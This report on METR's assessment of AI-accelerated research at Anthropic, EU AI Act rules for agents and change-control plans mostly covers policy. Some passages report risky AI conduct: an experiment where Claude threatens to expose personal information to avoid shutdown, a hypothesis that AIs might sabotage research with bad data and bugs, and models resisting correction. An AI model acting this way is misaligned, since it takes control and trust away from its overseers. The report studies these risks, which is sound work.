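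METR looked for limits on AI progress at Anthropic. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said that its understanding had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

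### How much faster is AI research going?

METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main conclusion was that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

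The benchmark part of this evidence is the estimate of 1.9 from the first section. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

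Several things could make the doubling look bigger than it is. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani relay METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The result also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the acceleration is real but concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate.

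Claimed gains in individual productivity are much larger. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. In an earlier survey about AI use, conducted in May, people told METR (2026) that their speed had risen by a median of three times, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

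Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues dispute it.

A tenfold gain for researchers can produce only a twofold gain in overall progress, because bottlenecks limit how much the first adds to the second. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

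Capabilities depend on computing power for training as well as on software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double in speed to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra suggests it has to be 2.5 to 3 times faster, and the growth rates in Genewein and colleagues give a similar figure, about three times on a logarithmic scale. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She assumes that software progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the gain in labour may need to be about tenfold to hold the new pace after several months.

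Cotra finds it striking that the 10 is so close to the employees' 12. The match is weak evidence, since METR had good reasons to distrust the 12, and a different assumption about how far labour can replace computing would change the 10 considerably. Her more important point is that a doubled pace would slip back unless the help from AI kept growing, because hiring has not sped up and ideas get harder to find. If the doubled pace holds for another year without a faster increase in computing, that would be better evidence that the feedback is strengthening than the doubling itself.

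She also writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires r to stay above 1 despite every brake. METR's finding cannot show this, because strong but fading feedback would also produce a single doubling of pace. Distinguishing compounding from fading feedback requires knowing whether each new model adds more to research than the last one did. Employees reported roughly twice the gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This is the right comparison, but it rests on the same kind of informal poll.

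Better data may be hard to get. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

Anthropic's own published figures are lower. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 later put it at about 1.7 times.

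These figures are consistent with METR's. METR explained that its estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models, and 1.7 is well within METR's margin of error. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

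Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, also uses a different baseline from METR's. It has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI. METR compared the current pace with that of one particular earlier period. If Anthropic had once sustained a faster pace than in that period, its progress could have doubled by METR's measure without doubling by the policy's. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

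Anthropic and METR disagree about the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

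Both sides had the same number but disagreed about how to describe it. If a legal duty began at exactly two, the difference between 1.97 and "roughly two" would decide whether the company had to act, even though that difference would be far smaller than the margin of error. A drafter could avoid some of this by setting the trigger at the point where a doubling becomes plausible, instead of where the company's best estimate reaches two.

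### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

People usually take Good's argument a step further and claim that an AI that can improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that people's reasons to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI that could create one. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

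His main example is an AI trained to make paper clips. The training rewards it for paper clips, but since it makes them by bending metal, it learns to pursue bending metal instead. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it occurs in real systems. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and it learned to collect keys, including keys it had no use for.

Suppose the paper-clip AI trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor may discover that casting clips is quicker and learn to pursue casting. It would then outcompete the original for metal. The original can't prevent this by copying its own goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. The original would therefore serve its own goal better by not building the successor.

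Whether an AI would hold back for this reason depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (making the successor's goals match its own). In three of the six possible orders, the AI can align successors before it recognises the risk, so nothing restrains it. Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk before it can align a successor, and will therefore wait. Recognising the risk is easy, since most people can follow the argument, but improving on the best existing AI takes rare expertise, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

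But AIs don't get to decide whether to improve themselves. Anthropic's models speed up research because its employees use them for research, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its code because its designers ran a loop that prompted it to. Salib acknowledges that people could push capabilities past the human level themselves, or get there by running millions of human-level AIs together. He also excludes systems unaware of their own goals from his argument, and says that attempts to improve AI with such tools deserve close scrutiny. These exceptions cover most of what the laboratories are doing now.

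The argument is also strongest for retraining, which can change a model's goals. Rewriting the scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so an AI that wanted to keep its goals would have much less reason to object to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through scaffold changes alone.

None of this refutes Salib's claim about an AI that is free to choose. But lawmakers can't count on AIs being reluctant to improve themselves, and might not welcome that reluctance. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to further progress might spoil researchers' data, plant bugs in their code and produce misleading results. People would then have lost some control over their systems, even though capabilities had stopped growing.

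### From faster progress to loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer find out what it is doing, correct it or stop it. Faster progress makes this more likely mainly by leaving less time for checks. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. In the growth model with r = 1.2, the first doubling takes a year, so the evaluators finish nine months before it ends. By the thirteenth doubling, almost seven years later, software doubles in three months, so the system they evaluated is already out of date when they report their results.

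The company then has to slow down or let AI do more of the evaluation, and competition pushes it to use more AI. If the evaluating models share the blind spots of the models they check, an unwanted goal could pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing. A sufficiently capable system might then resist correction, since it can't achieve most goals if it is switched off.

This sequence can stop at several points. Faster research can also produce better safety methods, and ReSI already uses an automated loop to make models harder to misuse. AI evaluators might catch flaws that people would miss. A system could be excellent at training models and still be unable to escape the computers it runs on. The skills that METR measured, on tasks with clear answers, may not carry over to deceiving or outmanoeuvring people.

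METR also treated acceleration and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold for acceleration. A low level of automation doesn't rule out trouble, however. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI had fully automated it. A law that applied only after full automation could therefore take effect when much of the time for checking had passed.

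## Limiting an agent by its stated purpose

The EU AI Act regulates most AI systems by their intended purpose, whatever their capability. The provider states the purpose, which determines the system's risk class, and the class determines what the provider and deployer must do. This method comes from European product law and suits products that do one thing, such as lifts. Agents are harder to classify because the same agent can book meetings and rank job applicants without any change to its code.

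### From purpose to duties

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the setting and any conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider has written in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation, so a careless claim in a brochure can widen it.

The Act has four risk classes, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Chatbots and some other systems carry transparency duties, so people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Most systems carry minimal risk. The strictest duties, in Articles 8 to 27, apply to high-risk systems, and a system can enter that class by two routes:

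- **Annex I** lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess it.
- **Annex III** lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on the list.

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. Having a person approve a system's results doesn't remove it from the high-risk class. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an Annex III system may fall outside the class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people.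 The provider has to document this assessment before sale and register the system.

The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as a receptionist asking a booking agent which of two patients sounds sicker. Such misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), so it doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. If a system is already high-risk, the provider's risk management has to cover such misuse.

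### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer can buy a low-risk system and use it for a high-risk purpose. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The software is the same, but its use is now high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's Annex III list.

Under Article 25, a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The same rule covers importers, distributors and other third parties, as well as anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system. In the summariser example, the employer would have to meet the duties of a company that sells recruitment software, even if it had only wanted help with CVs.

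The employer probably can't meet them alone, because it doesn't know how the vendor built the summariser. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, is meant to fix this. The original provider must now give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it technical access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the original provider had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

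That exception is fair to a vendor that never wanted the business, but it also gives every vendor a reason to write the exclusion. The exclusion leaves the customer with all the duties and no right to the vendor's help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could narrow the exception or at least explain what "clearly" requires.

### Agents with no single purpose

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the European Commission's AI Act service desk, confirms that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents. Agents must comply with the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. They must also meet transparency duties if they deal with people, and high-risk duties if their use is classed as high-risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

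This establishes that the Act applies to agents, but not which risk class a general-purpose agent belongs to. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent as meant for something else, or whether authorities could consider how people actually used it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) say that if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A sentence in the terms of service doesn't count as an exclusion if the provider's other material promotes the use. For example, a vendor has a high-risk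 system if its terms forbid using the agent for recruitment but its website shows the agent sorting CVs.

The Act's treatment of a use that everyone can foresee therefore depends on what the provider writes. If the provider clearly excludes ranking job applicants in all its materials, a customer who ranks them anyway is acting outside the system's purpose and may become the provider under Article 25. If the provider says nothing about it, ranking applicants is part of the purpose, and the provider has been selling a high-risk system from the start.

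Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to the provider, and under the draft guidelines a provider that advertises a do-anything assistant can't leave it to customers to define that purpose. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the user of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, and not its provider, defines the intended purpose in the regulatory sense. This fits cases where the provider has properly excluded the use, but as a general statement it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12) or the draft guidelines.

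The consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Is a fixed purpose the wrong tool for agents?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw". An agent chooses its own steps, so its path to a goal varies from run to run. Osmond and Jego conclude that the original developer cannot foresee those steps, and that a law built on foreseeable use therefore fails. They also argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes somebody else's open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database.

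Nannini and colleagues come close to the opposite view, arguing that an agent's internal design hardly affects its legal position, which depends on the domain it works in, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds has transparency duties. If a company integrates the same agent into credit or insurance decisions, it becomes high-risk. To determine an agent's legal position, the provider needs an inventory of the external actions it can take, the data and systems it touches and the people it affects, but doesn't need to predict its steps.

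Nannini and colleagues have the stronger argument, because Osmond and Jego confuse unforeseeable steps with unforeseeable uses. The vendor of a booking agent can predict that hospitals will use the agent to book appointments, even though it can't predict which calendar entry the agent will open next.

Osmond and Jego also make an argument that counts against their own position. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, warned that an agent's purposes might be "too wide". Osmond and Jego reply that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do, and that if it reads too much personal data, a developer failed to restrict its access. If they are right, the developer can foresee the range of actions the agent might take, even if not their order.

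The argument that the roles collapse is only partly right. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model is the provider of that agent, and Article 25 covers a customer that later changes the agent's purpose. But the role definitions don't settle who should be responsible for harm that arises only from the combination of model, loop and database.

Two objections remain, however. One is that a stated purpose limits what an agent is for but hardly limits how it pursues that purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, working in a simulated company, had a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they stopped. Its goal never changed, so this would not have violated a purpose statement unless the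 statement also listed forbidden methods, which would make it a rule about permissions. The same is true of the hospital agent in March, which opened clinical notes to do its intended job.

The other objection is that a stated purpose can put an agent in the right class without providing a way to test the agent. High-risk systems must be accurate, but accuracy can only be measured against a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that must balance efficiency, fairness and local policy when it allocates scarce housing assistance. Its purpose is clear and its class is easy to find, but two careful assessors could disagree about whether it had done its job well.

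### The hospital agent begins to rank patients

In June, the hospital agent learned from its booking logs to rank patients by urgency, but the vendor's documents still described an agent that books appointments. The Act defines the intended purpose by those documents, so on a literal reading the purpose had not changed.

Article 25 applies to a party that modifies the purpose, but here the agent picked up the new behaviour from its training data. The case would be simpler if someone had decided to make the change. If the vendor had advertised the ranking as a new feature, it would have changed the purpose itself and would be the provider of whatever resulted. If the hospital had instructed the agent to put sicker patients first, it would also have changed the purpose and might have become the provider.

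An authority could still make a decent case against the vendor because the result was foreseeable. The vendor chose the training data, and the logs were full of corrections that moved sicker patients forward. Foreseeability would count under the draft guidelines if the vendor had presented the agent as a general helper for hospital staff. It would count much less if the vendor had described only a booking tool, because the Commission's reasoning there concerns systems presented broadly. In that case, the authority would do better to ask whether the retraining was a substantial modification.

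Ranking could also make the agent high-risk. The medical-device route seems the most likely, because ranking by urgency means judging patients' health. But that route also depends on the stated purpose, so the mismatch between the documents and the behaviour comes up again. Annex III includes triage of emergency patients, though the vendor would argue that ordinary appointments are not emergencies. If Annex III did apply, the exception for narrow procedural tasks probably wouldn't help the vendor, because an agent that assesses people's health from their messages is very likely profiling them.

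Even if the agent is high-risk, the duties have not started. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Route into the high-risk class | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out, the one on quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another extension if the remaining standards are late.

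A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor sold the agent in 2026 and then left its design alone, the agent could go on ranking patients after August 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties. This gives vendors a reason to leave an old version unchanged, even one with known faults. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and that deadline would apply to the agent if the hospital counts as a public authority.

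### Too wide and too narrow

The vendor's wording makes a large difference to all of this. Suppose it is choosing between three purpose statements, each of which can be tested against an ordinary request and the behaviour that appeared in June.

| Stated purpose | Moving an appointment at a patient's request | Ranking patients by urgency |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports hospital staff in their daily work" | Inside | Inside |
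| "Books new outpatient appointments" | Outside | Outside |
| "Books, moves and cancels outpatient appointments. Does not assess or rank patients by medical need" | Inside | Outside |

The first statement can't serve as a limit because it covers everything the agent is likely to do. It is also hard to test the agent against, because no set of test cases could represent "daily work" in a hospital. Under the EU's draft guidelines, a purpose this broad would at least put the agent in the high-risk class. A legislature that copied the duty to state a purpose without attaching consequences to it would encourage the vaguest possible statements.

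The second statement fails on the first day, when a patient calls to reschedule. Staff will use the agent anyway and learn to ignore the stated purpose. After a few months the records contain thousands of harmless breaches, and an inspector has to search through them to find the ranking.

A vendor can also use a narrow statement of purpose to shed responsibility. It may exclude every sensitive use, sell to customers who obviously need those uses, and leave them to become providers under Article 25. The draft guidelines prevent the crude version by requiring all of the vendor's material to be consistent. Their general principles do not address a vendor whose documents are consistent but whose logs show customers ignoring the exclusion.

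The third statement works better because it covers the routine variations of the job and names the related use that the vendor has not assessed. But the vendor had to think of ranking in advance, and nobody can list everything an agent might learn from its logs.

A new part of the Act suggests how to cover uses that nobody listed. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks this rule if either producing the material is the system's intended purpose, or the provider lacks adequate safeguards and the system's design or capabilities make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification.

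A rule of this kind would cover the hospital agent's June ranking whatever the vendor's documents contained, because the training data made the ranking foreseeable, the retrained version produces it repeatedly, and the vendor had no safeguard against it. However, authorities would have to judge what each system can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, which takes far more expertise than reading the vendor's documents. That is manageable for a couple of recognisable kinds of image but would be much harder for every use in Annex III, so a drafter would do best to keep the list of outcomes short.

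### Research and development before release

None of these wordings would have affected what the vendor did in the autumn, when a copy of the agent worked on its successor. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, Article 2 exempts from the Act any research, testing or development of AI systems and models before their release or first use. The successor was still in development, so the vendor didn't have to give it a purpose, let alone a risk class.

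The Act could still apply to the agent doing the work, because it also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The vendor could claim that the agent was only a research tool, and a regulator could answer that it was a finished product doing a programmer's job. Winning that argument would gain the regulator little, because the agent's purpose would be writing software, and Nannini and colleagues do not mark coding agents as high-risk. They list them under transparency duties and, if the code ends up in products, cybersecurity law.

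The Commission cannot easily change this. It can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed, and AI development is not one of them. Adding a new area would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

Annex III of the EU AI Act does not cover the use of a model to help train another model. The annex selects uses by the people they affect, such as applicants, borrowers and pupils, and training a model does not yet affect anyone in that way. The danger comes from what the new model will be able to do. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do consider capability and autonomy, so they are the more promising part of EU law for this problem.

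A legislature could also end the exemption when a developer first uses a model to develop later ones, rather than when it releases the model. On its own, that change would take the exemption away from university groups as well as frontier developers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which its designers ran as a confined experiment, would lose the exemption as soon as one of its agents edited the next. The narrower exemption would therefore need a threshold based on computing power or capability, which a stated purpose can't provide.

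## Approving an agent's later changes in advance

An assessment made before sale goes out of date when the vendor updates the agent or the agent learns in use. A regulator could require a new assessment after every change, but companies would then delay updates, including those that fix faults. If it never required a new one, the original would soon no longer match the agent in use.

EU and US law both offer a partial way to avoid reassessing a product when it changes. The company describes the future changes before the first sale, and the initial assessment covers them along with the product.

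### The EU rule on substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Whether a later change calls for another one depends on the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23). A lawyer would apply it in steps:

1. Check that the system is high-risk and already on the market or in use. The rule covers no other systems.
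2. Ask whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. If it did, the change is not substantial.
3. If it didn't, ask whether the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, or alters the intended purpose. Either is enough to make the change substantial.
4. If the change is substantial, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer simply goes on using it. Anyone other than the original provider who made the change becomes the provider.

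The third step is the most open to dispute. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, discusses a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer also starts using it for promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is much less clear if the employer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, or only retrains the tool on the past year's applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

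The European Commission's *Recital 128* page doesn't settle this. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, which is a lower bar than the definition's "affected". In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

CERRE points out that, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect.

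Article 43(4) contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exception may not cover an update that engineers make by hand. A planned manual update would still not count as substantial at the second step, and CERRE concludes the same about a medical system whose vendor had declared the update in a change plan. The Digital Omnibus has since amended Article 43, but the Commission's website still shows the older wording, so anyone copying the exception will need to check the amended text.

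A weakness of the rule is that, for every high-risk use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and so approves its own future changes. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. The more changes a provider says it foresees, the fewer new assessments it will need.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

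General-purpose models come under separate rules. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore 10²⁵ operations. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

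The computation used to make a change is easy to record, but it doesn't measure how much the change affects the agent. Retraining the hospital agent on a few months of booking logs would use far less than a third of the original computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score by rewriting its scaffold, which used no training computation. Osmond and Jego similarly argue that a small, old model running in a loop with permission to write to a database is far more of an agent than a huge model that only produces text.

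The JRC, the Commission's research service, has explored measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it takes more work, and the result depends on which questions the tester thinks to ask.

### The American change plan

US medical-device law has a more detailed procedure. Manufacturers usually need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a device, and again before they make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, manufacturers don't need the second authorisation if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA authorised with the device.

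The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends a plan in three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and introduce each change.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

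*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the guidance explains when a modification still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding. The guidance replaced an earlier version, FDA (2024), which covered both automatic learning and manual updates. In that version, the FDA expected manufacturers to set the pass mark in advance and to test on data the model had never seen, generally from different sites than the training data.

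FDA also restricts what can go into a plan. Its 2024 draft guidance for devices of all kinds, which the law firm King & Spalding quotes, allowed only "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated" and ruled out listing every change a manufacturer might make. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that don't belong in a plan, including new patient populations and fixes for safety problems. Article 43(4) has no such limit, though a provider would struggle to argue that it had "pre-determined" a change it described only vaguely.

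The statute, U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, has two further safeguards that a drafter could copy. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell an unfinished product on the promise of updates. Second, if a later device reaches the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, it must be compared with the version of the existing device that FDA originally authorised. This stops small changes from accumulating from one product to the next.

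FDA's 2021 action plan for AI medical software describes an early case, Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. The agency authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications, almost three years before section 515C was enacted. Software like this suits advance approval because it does one job, and cardiologists can judge whether the images are good enough.

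### A change plan for the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital agent counts as high-risk, and the vendor's approved version books, moves and cancels outpatient appointments but does not assess or rank patients by medical need. A short plan, with illustrative numbers, might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the vendor commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining once a month on the hospital's booking logs, by the approved method. New wording for texts to patients |
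| Fixed test set | 2,000 past requests from three other hospitals, 300 of them from patients writing in a second language. Two schedulers have agreed on the correct bookings, and an outside laboratory holds the set |
| Error limit | Wrong bookings in at most 2% of all requests (40) and 3% of the second-language group (9) |
| Boundary check | 200 pairs of requests that differ only in how ill the patient sounds. The agent must offer both patients the same slot in at least 196 pairs |
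| Rollback | If staff correct more than 4% of bookings in any week, the vendor restores the previous approved version within four hours and informs the regulator |
| Changes that always need new approval | New tools or data sources, another underlying model, another training method, new groups of patients, any assessment of medical need, any change to the tests |

The vendor then prepares three monthly updates.

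| | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bookings, of 2,000 | 31 | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong bookings in the second-language group, of 300 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Pairs with the same slot, of 200 | 199 | 198 | 117 |
| Outcome | Passes | Fails the test | Falls outside the plan |

The vendor can release the April version without asking anyone. The May version is acceptable overall but makes too many mistakes with second-language patients, so the hospital keeps the April version while the vendor improves the training data and tries again. A failed test doesn't require new approval, because the vendor never released the change.

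In the June retraining, the agent learned to rank patients by urgency. The June version has the fewest errors of the three, and the vendor used a permitted method and permitted data to produce it. But in 83 of the 200 pairs, the agent offered the two patients different slots, and the vendor finds that the sicker-sounding patient usually got the earlier one. The vendor needs a new assessment to keep this behaviour, which could be worth the trouble because doctors would see sicker patients sooner. Otherwise, the vendor can remove the receptionists' corrections from the training data and submit an ordinary update.

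A plan that listed only "monthly retraining on booking logs" would have allowed the June version. A plan therefore has to limit the results of a change as well as the procedure. Article 43(4) supports this because it requires the provider to determine in advance the changes to the system "and its performance".

A careful vendor would also want to try each version on a few real patients before releasing it to everyone. In the EU, the exemption for research before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. CERRE explains that Article 60 allows such tests of high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and participants' informed consent.

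### Tools and memory added at run time

The hospital plan works because the vendor trains and tests each new version before releasing it. If an agent connects to a new tool halfway through a task, or keeps notes that affect its later decisions, it changes without a release, so nobody runs the tests.

CERRE lists external tools, new data sources, scaffolding and revised standing instructions among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so a new tool could well be a substantial modification. Memory is harder to classify, because an agent that writes a note to itself may only be operating as designed. Nannini and colleagues say that telling expected adaptation from substantial modification is a particular problem for agents, and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

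The fix for tools is a closed list of what the agent may use, enforced by software that the agent can't edit. For memory, the vendor could regularly test a copy of the agent with all its saved notes, or delete the notes on a schedule. Deleting them is cheaper but also erases useful information, such as which patients can only come in the afternoon.

Many general-purpose agents never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare them with. CERRE describes an agent that enters a high-risk area by itself while working towards a broader goal, although no one deployed it for that purpose, and calls for guidance on who would be responsible. A legislature could at least require providers of such agents to record their tools, permissions and test results at release, which would give later assessors a baseline.

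### Small changes that add up

If the hospital plan had compared each version only with the one before it, and allowed the error rate to rise by up to 0.3 percentage points each time, twelve monthly updates could have raised the rate from 1.5% to 5.1% without any of them failing the comparison. A fixed limit on the error rate prevents this. So does comparing every candidate with both the original version and the latest one, as ReSI's safety retraining loop does.

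These rules protect only what the tests measure. An agent could become slightly more insistent about early-morning slots every month without any single month's change looking like a new product. As a backstop, CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodically reassessing whether a series of minor updates together amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series. The paper's concern about drift is more persuasive because its general advice, to keep routine updates outside the regime, suits companies like these.

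A change to one product can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, one of which scores patients' risk before surgery. Its vendor recalibrates the score under a declared plan, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the ward's alarm system also uses the score to decide how closely to watch each patient. Its makers validated it with the old scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

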